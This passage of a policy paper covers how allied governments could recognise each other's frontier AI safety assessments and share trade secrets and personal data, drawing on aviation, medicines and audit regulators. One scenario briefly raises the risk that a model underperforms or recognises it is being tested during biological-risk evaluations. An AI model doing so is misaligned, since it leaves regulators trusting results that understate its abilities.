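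The aviation example suggests that an importing authority needs a complete list of what has changed and a way to check that list. It also needs staff who could do the assessment alone if trust broke down. Maintaining such a staff would be hard for the EU's small AI Office and harder still for most smaller allies.

### How far frontier AI meets the conditions

Aviation regulators could accept each other's findings because their rules were comparable, each knew the other was competent, each had access to the evidence, and each could withdraw. Comparable rules are the condition that frontier AI is furthest from meeting. The United States has no federal safety standard for frontier models, and the EU's Code of Practice lets each developer define its own levels of dangerous capability, so there is no common standard for a model to pass. Even without a US standard, CAISI, the American testing institute,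 could test a model against European requirements and certify the result to the AI Office, as the FAA does for EASA. The AI Office would first have to write requirements precise enough for another body to apply.

Competence is easier to build. The testing institutes have already found and corrected differences in their methods through joint tests, and they could next audit each other's work, as the aviation authorities do. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the countries they reviewed had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. An agreement open to every ally would therefore have to admit some countries before they had done much technical work that others could judge. Starting with two or three experienced institutes would avoid this.

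Governments differ in their access to evidence. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, while most other governments have to ask for access. Secrecy is another obstacle when CAISI tests a model in a classified facility, because an ally cannot rely on a result if it isn't allowed to see how the testers obtained it.

The right to withdraw recognition of a foreign assessment is most useful when the model runs only on its developer's servers. Grounding the 737 MAX worked because regulators knew where the aircraft were, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Allies should therefore demand more evidence before they recognise a foreign assessment of such a model.

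An AI model is also harder to certify than an aircraft. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety arguments in aviation and nuclear power assume the system has a precise specification and fails in known ways. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Its behaviour can change with the wording of a request, further training or access to new tools. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

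An assessment would therefore have to name the version tested and lapse when something important changed. Such a rule could draw on aviation's ten criteria. Further training, access to new tools or a weaker safeguard could each require a new review, while a small correction would not. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting the developer alone decide which changes are small.

### What existing certificates can cover

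Article 39 of the AI Act already lets the EU authorise an assessment body in another country to do the work of a European "notified body", an independent organisation that checks certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. The EU must have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

Article 39 of the EU AI Act does not apply to frontier models, because the AI Office supervises them and notified bodies do not certify them. Under an agreement with the EU, a Canadian laboratory could check a facial recognition system for the European market, but not approve a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU would need a new legal basis to give a foreign test of a frontier model the same standing as that laboratory's check.

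Private certification has its own form of mutual recognition. A certifier audits a company, a national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent, and accreditation bodies in different countries accept each other's work through international networks. A company can use this system to obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

That certificate covers the company's management system. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. The auditor does not have to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model. Regulators could reasonably accept the certificate for questions about governance, which would reduce a developer's paperwork a little. Lee and colleagues suggest ISO 42001 as one of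 the standards a government assessor might use to check a developer's safety case, but they would also have the assessor verify the evidence and check that safeguards still work.

It may not yet be possible to certify the model itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes the British testing institute's view in 2024 that evaluations could not provide confident assurance that a system was safe. Small changes to a prompt can alter a score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. For now, allies could agree to accept that a test took place and to accept its results, and each could decide separately whether the model was safe enough.

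### Certifying countries, projects or chips

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international AI organisation should certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's oversight met an agreed minimum, and leave the country to supervise its own developers. To enforce this, countries could refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified places and restrict exports of specialised chips to them. The plan borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

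A certified country can still have a careless developer, or a regulator that misses something. The FAA was among the most respected aviation authorities when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Supporters can answer that no importing country has enough staff to inspect every foreign product, so each has to judge foreign regulators anyway. They can also say that importing countries could keep technical checks for novel models.

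The trade measures are harder to defend. Most leading developers are American, so an ally that enforced the measures against the United States would lose access to the best models. A group of countries acting together would have more leverage, but the US government would probably retaliate against an import ban. The measures are more plausible against a small country that tries to attract developers with weak rules.

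In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an international agency that would monitor particular companies and data centres as well as national rules. He also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulatory regime. The agreement would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits and eventually monitoring features built into the chips.

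Belfield answers three criticisms of the comparison with nuclear energy. One is that governments do not agree on how dangerous frontier AI is, whereas they agreed on the danger of nuclear material when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Belfield replies that the leading governments already accept that frontier AI could pose serious security risks, and that evaluations will supply evidence on the rest. This reply has held up only in part, because governments now have much more evidence but still disagree about what to do.

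Belfield responds to the objection that software is intangible by arguing that training is tangible, since it takes huge data centres and chips from a very concentrated industry. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield also points out that most assessments credit the nuclear agency with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations, though some critics call it a failure.

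Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers could spread training across many sites. It also has a political weakness, because denying chips puts pressure on countries that import them, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them. The agreement could help the United States check on others without giving its allies much assurance about American developers. Allies might obtain that assurance by making inspections in the United States a condition of joining, but the United States would have little reason to accept this unless it badly wanted the agreement.

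Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that relies on the existing testing institutes. Above a computing threshold, an international network of these institutes would oversee audits of a developer's models, security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Evaluations of models are unreliable, so a decision to pause might rest on a doubtful test. Auditing security and governance as well reduces that risk, because failures there are easier to establish than a hidden capability. But few governments would let a foreign institute halt development at their most valuable companies.

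Faveri and colleagues' plan would require much less of governments. They want "regulatory interoperability", meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules, such as several countries writing the same technical standard into law. Their timetable for governments puts early standards in the first 18 months, verification systems between months 24 and 48, and cross-border integration between months 36 and 60. Five years is a long time in AI, and Faveri and colleagues admit that copying existing rules also entrenches them. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would benefit from simpler rules. The order of these steps is still sensible, because the aviation authorities also tested each other's systems before accepting each other's findings.

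### A biological-risk report offered to the EU and Japan

Suppose that in 2027 an American developer tests whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons. In a trial, novices who use the model plan a dangerous experiment no better than novices who use only a search engine. The model also scores poorly on difficult laboratory questions. CAISI gives the model the same questions and gets similar scores. The developer then asks the EU's AI Office and Japan's testing institute to accept its report on the tests in place of further testing.

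Both governments would first have to decide how much they can conclude from the results. Scholefield and colleagues summarise an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology differs from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti favours trials with real novices, which would persuade policymakers more easily. The poor score here is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its full ability, so both governments would want to know how hard the testers tried and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test.

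The table lists what else each would need. The European column follows the Code of Practice. Japan has no equivalent law, so its column shows what officials could reasonably ask for.

| Question | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| What would acceptance mean? | The tests count as evidence in the model report that the developer must file | The institute relies on the tests in its advice, or a ministry does when it buys the model |
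| What must the report cover? | Biological risk, with separate evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | A list that officials would first have to write, including tests in Japanese |
| What evidence must come with it? | All relevant results and methods, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test | The same material, if the developer agrees |
| How can officials check it? | Test the model themselves, under the AI Office's legal powers | Repeat part of the tests, with access that the developer grants |
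| What about secret passages? | The developer may remove only what a national security law requires | The developer's consent and a confidentiality arrangement |
| What if the model changes? | An updated report, generally every six months | A written promise of notice, and a new check by government buyers after a major update |

The AI Office could accept the trial as evidence without accepting the developer's conclusion that the risk was low enough. It would have to judge that for itself under EU law, even if CAISI agreed with the developer. It would also need to know whether the version on sale in Europe had the same safeguards as the one CAISI tested. If American law barred disclosure of the laboratory questions, officials in Brussels might test the model with a similar set of their own.

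For Japan the main difficulty is that no rule requires the report, so a foreign assessment has no requirement to satisfy. The government could solve this for its own purchases by stating in its procurement guideline which foreign tests it accepts and on what terms. After the joint exercises, Japan's institute could add the tests in Japanese fairly cheaply.

Neither government would need to repeat the trial with novices, which is the slowest and most expensive part. Each could choose a sample of the questions, run it on the version sold locally and compare the scores. This resembles technical validation in aviation, where the importer examines a limited part of the work and relies on the exporter for the rest. If the scores differed by more than an agreed margin, the importer would be entitled to the full logs and could delay acceptance.

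These conditions make sense for a reassuring report. If the trial instead showed that the model gave novices substantial help, the EU and Japan should act before checking everything. EASA made the same distinction with the MAX. After the first crash, it adopted the FAA's emergency safety instructions the day they came out, but it later spent 20 months on its own review before agreeing that the aircraft was safe. A false alarm would cost the developer some sales, so the first response should be temporary, such as a delayed launch or tighter limits on biology questions while another institute repeats the test.

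## Trade secrets: how medicines regulators share them

Japan's testing institute would need the developer's consent and a confidentiality arrangement to read the secret passages of an American developer's report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European medicines regulators signed their first such arrangement in 2003, but until 2017 the FDA removed trade secrets from the factory inspection reports it sent to Europe. The FDA needed a new power from Congress to include them, and an American AI regulator would probably need a similar one.

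### What a full report gives away

A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes care to protect. Training methods are the clearest example in a frontier AI report. A rival that learned how a developer prepared its data could copy the technique without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. A rival could also use figures on computing power to estimate what a model cost, and figures on planned computing power to guess when the next one is coming.

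Test results show customers and competitors where a model is weak. If the tests concern weapons or hacking, the questions and answers could also help an attacker. An outside evaluator's files can be as sensitive as the developer's own. Kodama and Chen explain that, under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluators may need a version of the model with few safeguards, a view of its internal activity, and details of its training data.

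The Code also requires a developer to specify which kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders. A regulator can use this list to judge how safe the model's weights are, but a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn whether the company expects to keep spies out.

Some of this information is dangerous to publish even though it isn't a trade secret. For example, a list of unrepaired security flaws has no commercial value to the developer but would be very useful to a thief. A law that protected only trade secrets might not cover such a list.

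### What officials may not pass on

The U.S. Trade Secrets Act could make it a crime for an American official to warn an ally. It forbids federal employees to disclose what they learn at work about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations to any extent "not authorized by law". Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs. The Act has no general exception for allied governments. Before an evaluator at CAISI, the American testing institute, could send a developer's training methods to the British government, the institute would have to find a law that allowed it or get the developer's permission.

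Freedom-of-information law lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public. In 2019 the Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in this exemption and overturned more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Courts had usually asked whether publication was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. Now it is enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government "under an assurance of privacy", as Mondaq quotes the Court. Most unpublished test results should qualify. But the exemption only lets an agency refuse requests from the public, and does not authorise it to send the information abroad.

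In Europe, the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 lets companies sue people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets. It does not excuse companies from laws that require them to give secrets to the authorities. Under the preamble to the AI Act (*Recital 167*, published by the European Commission), everyone who applies the Act, including the authorities, should protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information.

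The public also has a right to see documents held by EU institutions, including documents they received from others. An institution can refuse access if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU's courts make the final decision in disputes. An American regulator that sends a file to an EU institution therefore cannot be certain it will stay secret.

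Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which Arnold and Llerena cited in their discussion of stolen weights, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement. It is unclear whether the EU has such an arrangement for AI. Its arrangement with the FDA would not help because it covers medicines.

The American state laws protect published and unpublished documents differently. A developer may black out parts of a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. All three states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests. Illinois also exempts unredacted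 audit reports and auditors' working papers, in case the state ever obtains them.

The California Legislature requires state officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they pass on an incident report, and Illinois does the same. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets officials choose whether to consider these risks. New York is the only one of the three states whose list of recipients might include a foreign regulator, so an ally would do best to ask New York first.

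### How the FDA gained the power to share trade secrets

The EU and the United States first agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories in 1998, but they never fully implemented the agreement. According to PharmTech, they disagreed about how far to protect companies' confidential information, and the FDA doubted that every national regulator in the EU was competent. Those doubts became critical after ten more countries joined the EU in 2004.

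Meanwhile, the regulators took the smaller step of signing a confidentiality arrangement. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Commission and the FDA signed it on 12 September 2003 (EMA 2023). This let them exchange confidential information about matters such as applications to sell a medicine, side effects and planned inspections. But the FDA still blacked out trade secrets in its inspection reports, the EMA told the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. A European official reading such a report might learn that a factory had a fault but not which step of the manufacturing process it affected.

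Congress changed the law in July 2012. The new provision in the U.S. Code, section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, works in three steps:

1. The head of the FDA certifies that the foreign government has the legal authority to protect trade secrets and has shown that it can. Nobody more junior may make this decision.
2. The foreign government promises in writing to keep the information from the public, unless the company agrees in writing to its release or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.
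3. The FDA may then share trade secrets in two situations. It may share information about a factory inspection if the other government could have obtained it anyway and will use it only for civil regulation. It may share other trade secrets to support an investigation or prompt one, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

Congress also allowed the FDA to refuse public requests for certain drug information that a foreign government supplied voluntarily, in confidence and under a written agreement. This protection lasts for as long as the agreement specifies, or up to 36 months if the agreement gives no date. The FDA cannot use this protection to withhold information from Congress or an American court.

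The FDA first used the new power with the EU five years later, on 23 August 2017, when it exchanged written commitments with the EMA and the Commission's health department. The table compares the European commitments, as published by the FDA, with the FDA's own.

| | European promises | FDA promises |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from public requests | Use any suitable exception in the EU's public access law, in good faith | Do not publish, relying on American secrecy and freedom-of-information laws |
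| When publication is allowed | The company agrees in writing, or the US declares a relevant health emergency | The owner agrees in writing, or the European side confirms that the information is no longer secret |
| Use of trade secrets from inspections | Civil and administrative regulation only | No equivalent limit |
| A court or legislature demands the information | Tell the FDA promptly, if this would not harm the inquiry, and try to prevent publication | Tell the European side promptly, and try to prevent publication |
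| A change in law affects these promises | Tell the FDA promptly | Tell the European side promptly |

The FDA accepted a European promise to use the exceptions to public disclosure in good faith, even though European officials could not guarantee that a court would agree with them. AI regulators could reasonably accept the same risk, since demanding complete certainty would rule out sharing with almost any democracy.

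Neither set of promises creates legal rights or obligations, so a company whose secrets leaked could not sue under them. The main sanction is that the other side may stop sharing, which matters to agencies that depend on each other every day. According to the EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements*, the EMA and the FDA have stationed officials at each other's offices since 2009. The same sanction would deter AI regulators less, because they exchange little so far.

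The 2017 commitments did not automatically cover national regulators in the EU, so the FDA had to sign a separate agreement with each country before sharing unredacted inspection reports with it (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). Until then, the EMA could give that country's regulator other confidential information, but not trade secrets.

The regulators then revived their agreement to recognise each other's inspections, and it took effect on 1 November 2017. The EU had accepted the FDA's competence that June, but the FDA assessed each member state separately. It had accepted seven of today's 27 members by the start date and reached the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. These assessments took five years in all, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. The FDA did not finish its assessments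 for veterinary medicines until 29 May 2026, according to the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

Mutual recognition of inspections still does not cover human vaccines, products made from human plasma, or experimental medicines. The confidentiality commitments are broader and cover medicines before and after they go on sale. The two sides can therefore discuss an experimental drug in confidence without accepting each other's inspections of the factory that makes it. AI regulators could likewise start sharing trade secrets long before they are ready to accept each other's assessments.

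### What would work for AI, and what would not

Congress could give CAISI, or a new federal regulator, much the same powers in a short section of an AI law. Once a senior official had certified an ally and the ally had promised to protect the information, the agency could send it trade secrets when a model threatened serious harm. The law should also protect what allies send to the United States, because Britain might hesitate to give CAISI an unpublished test result that a journalist could obtain through a public records request.

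However, one of the FDA's conditions would exclude most allies. The FDA may share trade secrets from an inspection only with a government that could have obtained them itself. The EU's AI Office could meet that condition because it can demand documents from developers, but Britain, Canada and Japan depend on developers' cooperation, so they would receive trade secrets only when there was a danger to warn them about. The condition presumably prevents a foreign government from using the FDA to obtain information that its own law doesn't let it demand, and developers would want it for the same reason. A law on AI could accept the developer's written consent as an alternative.

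Removing names also protects AI developers much less than drug companies. There are many medicine factories, so a report without a name or address may be hard to trace. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a release date or an unusual feature can identify one. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymized information about the incidents it reviews. If a year has only one incident, competitors will probably guess whose it was. Allies should therefore assume that every reader of a shared report will know which company it concerns.

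Developers may also worry that a foreign government will help a competitor. France wants Mistral AI to succeed, for example, and Canada wants Cohere to succeed. This need not prevent an agreement, since the FDA agreed to share trade secrets with several European countries that had large drug companies. But drug regulators have little to do with industrial policy, while AI regulators often work in a department that also promotes the industry. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the European Commission both funds and supervises European AI. An AI agreement could name the officials who may read a report and bar them from work on subsidies or government investment.

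It could also limit how officials use the information. The largest developers already set such limits among themselves. Under a March 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. This list is more precise than the FDA's "civil regulatory purposes", and companies that already let competitors use their information for these purposes would find it hard to object to governments doing the same.

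Classified findings are harder to share than trade secrets. The 2017 commitments mention "designated national security information" as something the medicines regulators might exchange, but they do not replace the rules on classified documents. Suppose CAISI tests a model in a classified facility and finds that it can solve a difficult problem in nuclear weapons design. The result could be classified, and the developer's consent to sharing it would not change that. American officials could then send it only to cleared recipients in countries with an agreement on protecting classified information. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 2007, but it does not oblige either side to release anything.

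CAISI could ask for permission to send allies a short unclassified warning with the model's name, the general danger and CAISI's recommended safeguard. Allies could not check the warning, but they could still act on it at once, as Europe's aviation regulator did with the American emergency instructions for the 737 MAX.

AI regulators also cannot wait as long as the medicines regulators, which took 14 years to get from their first confidentiality arrangement to exchanging trade secrets. If Congress granted a similar power for AI in 2027 and the US regulator took as long as the FDA did to use it with the EU, the EU would receive the first unredacted report in 2032. Asking for the developer's consent would be faster, but the developer could refuse.

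### Do developers claim too much secrecy?

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for AI developers, warns that exchanges of safety information quickly lose their value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It reports that the first year of its own agreement led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies. It does not publish what they exchanged, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements were. The fear is reasonable, because a court cannot undo what competitors learn from a leaked training method.

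Critics reply that companies can call almost anything a trade secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the AI Act lets companies invoke trade secrecy with little evidence, while the authorities may demand only what is "strictly necessary", a phrase the Act does not define. An unsupported confidentiality claim can then delay enforcement while the authorities try to get access to the documents. The Act also has no built-in way to resolve such disputes, according to the post.

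This criticism is less convincing for frontier models in the EU than for AI systems in general, because developers there have few grounds for hiding trade secrets from the regulator itself. Companies that signed the Code of Practice can withhold almost nothing from their reports to the AI Office, and the Office can fine developers that refuse to provide information.

Excessive secrecy claims are more likely to succeed when the AI Office considers passing a report to another country. The Office would have to decide whether a passage is really secret, and an official gets in more trouble for wrongly releasing a passage than for wrongly withholding one. The American rules also favor withholding. Federal employees risk prison for disclosing too much but face no comparable penalty for disclosing too little, and the 2019 ruling made it easier for a company to show that its information is confidential.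 The state laws require developers to justify redactions but do not assign anyone to check the justifications.

Allies could correct some of this in their reporting rules. When filing a report, a developer would mark each passage it considers secret, explain what harm disclosure to an allied regulator would do, and give a date when the secrecy should end. The regulator could reject a claim after hearing the developer. An end date makes particular sense in AI because a training schedule loses most of its commercial value once the model is on sale. A method for defeating safeguards may stay dangerous for much longer, so its end date should depend on when the developer fixes the weakness.

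### One report in three tiers

Regulators can share a report selectively by dividing it into a public summary, a file that only regulators receive, and material that officials may read but not copy. The table shows this division for an imaginary report on a model that is good at hacking. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the report | Public summary | File for allied regulators | Read on site, without copying |
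|---|---|---|---|
| Training | More than 10²⁶ operations | 4 × 10²⁶ operations, finished in March 2027 | Training methods and model design, only if an investigation needs them |
| Hacking tests | The model can help skilled attackers | It completed 14 of 40 simulated attacks, against 6 for the previous model; test settings and number of attempts | Full logs, including working attack code |
| Safeguards | The developer blocks dangerous requests and monitors accounts | Testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts | The exact prompts that worked |
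| Protection of the weights | Designed to stop criminals and dishonest staff | An outside audit found two serious weaknesses, one of them still open | Where the open weakness is and how to exploit it |
| Next model | Nothing | Expected within six months, with greater hacking ability | Planned computing power and training schedule |

The middle column gives an ally enough information to decide whether to restrict the model, run its own tests or ask for more. It also contains figures that would embarrass the developer or interest a competitor, so it needs a confidentiality arrangement. But a leak would not show anyone how to carry out an attack or build the model.

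Illinois has already written rules similar to the arrangement in the last column. When its audits begin in 2028, a developer can require auditors to read the unredacted documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The state's agency and Attorney General will receive only a redacted audit report, so they could not give an ally the full version. An agreement on inspection could let an allied official read the same documents as the auditor under the same conditions.

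Reading on site also reduces the problem of public-records requests, because a government usually does not have to release a document it does not hold. The official's notes might still be open to a request, so the arrangement should cover them too. But officials reading on site cannot run the data through their own software or show it to a more expert colleague. For test logs that run to thousands of pages, the developer or home regulator would have to provide a secure computer with analysis tools.

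A small country may not be able to send a specialist to San Francisco for every new model. Several allies could share a specialist, or station an official at a partner's office, as the EMA and the FDA do. That person could read the restricted material and report a conclusion to each government, such as whether the unresolved weakness was serious enough to justify delaying the model's release. The developer would have to agree in advance on what these conclusions may contain, to avoid a new dispute about secrecy each time.

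## Personal data: how audit and securities regulators share it

A confidentiality arrangement like the FDA's protects companies' secrets, but an AI incident file can also contain information about private individuals. European law restricts sending that information abroad, even if the company agrees. American regulators of auditors and investment firms ran into these restrictions after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They eventually reached workable arrangements, but AI regulators could not copy them unchanged, because the arrangement for auditors excludes health data, which an AI investigation may need.

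### What an incident file contains about people

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about a living person whom someone can identify. An AI incident file may contain:

- users' conversations with the model
- account details, such as email and IP addresses
- health information, from medical records or from the conversations themselves
- the names of victims, relatives and witnesses
- the names of the developer's employees

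The GDPR protects some of this data more strictly, including information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. People tell chatbots about all of these. They also mention their doctors, partners and children, who may never have used the chatbot.

Most reports that allies might exchange need almost no personal data. A safety framework, a set of test results or a figure for computing power describes a model or a company. A warning about stolen weights needs no personal data beyond the name of a contact. The samples of inputs and outputs that the Code of Practice requires come from the developer's tests, not from its customers.

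The main exception is the analysis of an incident's root cause, because the Code requires it to include the inputs and outputs that contributed to the incident. If a chatbot's advice led to a death, those inputs and outputs are the user's conversations with it.

### Three ways to send data out of the EU

An EU regulator would first check whether the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the other country. This is a formal finding that the country's protection of personal data is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's (Rijo 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*). If there is an adequacy decision, the regulator can send personal data there without extra safeguards.

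The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the UK in 2021 and renewed it in December 2025, so the AI Office could send personal data to a British regulator fairly easily. Sending it to Japan would be harder because Japan's adequacy decision covers only private organisations, according to *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020). The guidelines come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. On those terms, Japan's testing institute could not receive a European file under the decision, although a company in Tokyo could.

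Without an adequacy decision, the two regulators can make their own agreement. They need prior approval from a data protection authority if it is a non-binding administrative arrangement, but not if it is legally binding, such as a treaty. Either way, the agreement must limit what the receiving regulator does with the data and how long it keeps them. People must be able to see and correct their data, complain to an independent body and obtain a remedy, and the sending regulator must be able to stop the transfers.

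The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it follows a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which offers much the same choice of routes. Its supervisor is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The last resort is a set of exceptions for specific situations. One allows a transfer that is necessary for important reasons of public interest, if EU or national law recognises that interest. The AI Act provides for exchanging confidential information with foreign regulators, which could help the AI Office rely on this exception. But the EDPB interprets the exceptions narrowly, mainly for occasional transfers, and they cannot become "the rule" in practice, according to JD Supra's *EDPB Publishes Final Recommendations*. The public-interest exception might cover one urgent file after a disaster, but probably not a monthly exchange of incident reports.

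The EDPB's guidelines on agreements do not cover transfers for defence, state security or criminal investigations. If a chatbot helped someone plan an attack, AI regulators might need to leave sharing the conversations to the police, who have separate rules.

### The Data Privacy Framework covers companies

European regulators cannot use the EU–US Data Privacy Framework to send personal data to American regulators. The Commission adopted the framework in 2023 as an adequacy decision for American companies that certify that they follow its rules. Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) calls it a self-certification system. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026. CAISI cannot join because it is a government body.

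The Framework was still in force in November 2026, but its future is uncertain. The EU's highest court struck down the Framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. In September 2025 a lower EU court rejected a challenge to the current Framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who appealed the next month (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, did not expect a hearing before the end of 2026.

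The US Supreme Court added to the doubts on 29 June 2026, when it upheld in *Trump v. Slaughter* the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the Framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose lawsuits brought down both earlier deals. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and concludes that the whole structure has collapsed. The EDPB asked the European Commission in July to review the Framework. American and European officials replied at a conference in November that the ruling had no practical effect on it, partly because complaints go through several other procedures before they reach the FTC.

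The ruling does not directly affect agreements between regulators, which rely on other institutions for oversight. But those agreements must also give people protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, including independent supervision. If the EU's highest court decided that American oversight bodies were not independent enough, critics could use its reasoning against an AI agreement too.

American developers depend more directly on the Framework, although they can also use standard contracts that the GDPR allows. A developer in San Francisco may already hold its European users' conversations on American servers. An American regulator with the legal power to demand them could then ask the developer for them without involving EU authorities.

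### Audit inspections in France and Belgium

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created, inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In 2021, it oversaw about 850 firms in other countries. Its inspectors examine audit files, which name the people who did the audits.

France's audit regulator, the H3C, signed a cooperation agreement with the PCAOB in 2013 and renewed it in 2016, but the agreement expired in 2019 (PCAOB, 2021). In mid-2020 the PCAOB's chairman said the board could not inspect auditors in France, Belgium, China or Hong Kong. The French and Belgian agreements were awaiting approval from data protection authorities, while talks with China had produced no firm agreement (Mondaq, *SEC Staff Roundtable on Emerging Markets*, 2020).

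The H3C formally submitted its draft on personal data to the French data protection authority on 19 November 2020. The EDPB issued its opinion on 2 February 2021, and the H3C and the PCAOB renewed their cooperation that year. Belgium took two years to negotiate its own agreement with the PCAOB, according to the Belgian Audit Oversight Board's *The Belgian audit oversight College signs a cooperation agreement*. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision n° 03/2021 du 7 avril 2021* (2021) lists much the same guarantees as the French text. Once Belgium signed, the PCAOB could inspect every European firm that audited a company listed in the United States.

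Belgium had a strong reason to finish negotiating, because a new American law would have barred Belgian companies from US stock markets if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors every three years. An AI developer faces no such deadline and can keep selling its model while regulators negotiate.

The French arrangement shows in detail what the European authorities wanted. Under its terms, as set out in the EDPB's *Stellungnahme 05/2021 zum Entwurf einer Verwaltungsvereinbarung über die Übermittlung personenbezogener Daten* (2021), the PCAOB mainly asks for the names and professional activities of people who worked on an audit or managed the firm. It may use the data only to oversee auditors, and it may not make a legal decision about someone by automated means alone. The H3C may not send it any sensitive data.

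People can first complain to either regulator, which tries to settle the matter. If that fails, a hearing officer inside the PCAOB examines the complaint, and a separate reviewer can then examine the hearing officer's decision. The officer and the reviewer both work independently, and their decisions bind the PCAOB. People can also seek a remedy, including compensation, under French law.

### The securities regulators' arrangement

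Securities regulators reached their arrangement sooner. They need personal data to investigate offences such as insider trading, where the evidence may include a trader's account records. IOSCO, their international association, and ESMA, the EU's securities authority, sent the EDPB a draft on 2 January 2019, after several rounds of discussion. The EDPB approved the draft's safeguards on 12 February. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published its signed copy the same year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Conduct Regulator Publishes Arrangements for Sharing Personal Data with Non-EEA Authorities* (2019).

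The table compares this arrangement, as the EDPB's *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019) describes it, with the French one for auditors.

| | Securities regulators, 2019 | French and American audit regulators, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any European securities regulator and its foreign counterparts, if they sign | The H3C and the PCAOB |
| Notice of a data breach | As soon as possible | Within 24 hours where possible |
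| Passing data to others in the same country | Allowed without consent if the law requires it, or if the purpose is consistent and the regulator's work requires it | Only to listed bodies, usually after asking the H3C for written consent; the US securities regulator must give assurances |
| Complaints that the regulators cannot settle | A court or other competent body; also non-binding mediation | Two independent reviewers whose decisions bind the PCAOB; remedies under French law |
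| Checks on compliance | Internal reviews, and periodic reviews by a group set up under the arrangement | Internal reviews, and a review by the PCAOB's oversight office if the H3C asks |
| If the receiver breaks its promises | The sender stops sending, and the group can recommend excluding the receiver | The sender can stop sending |

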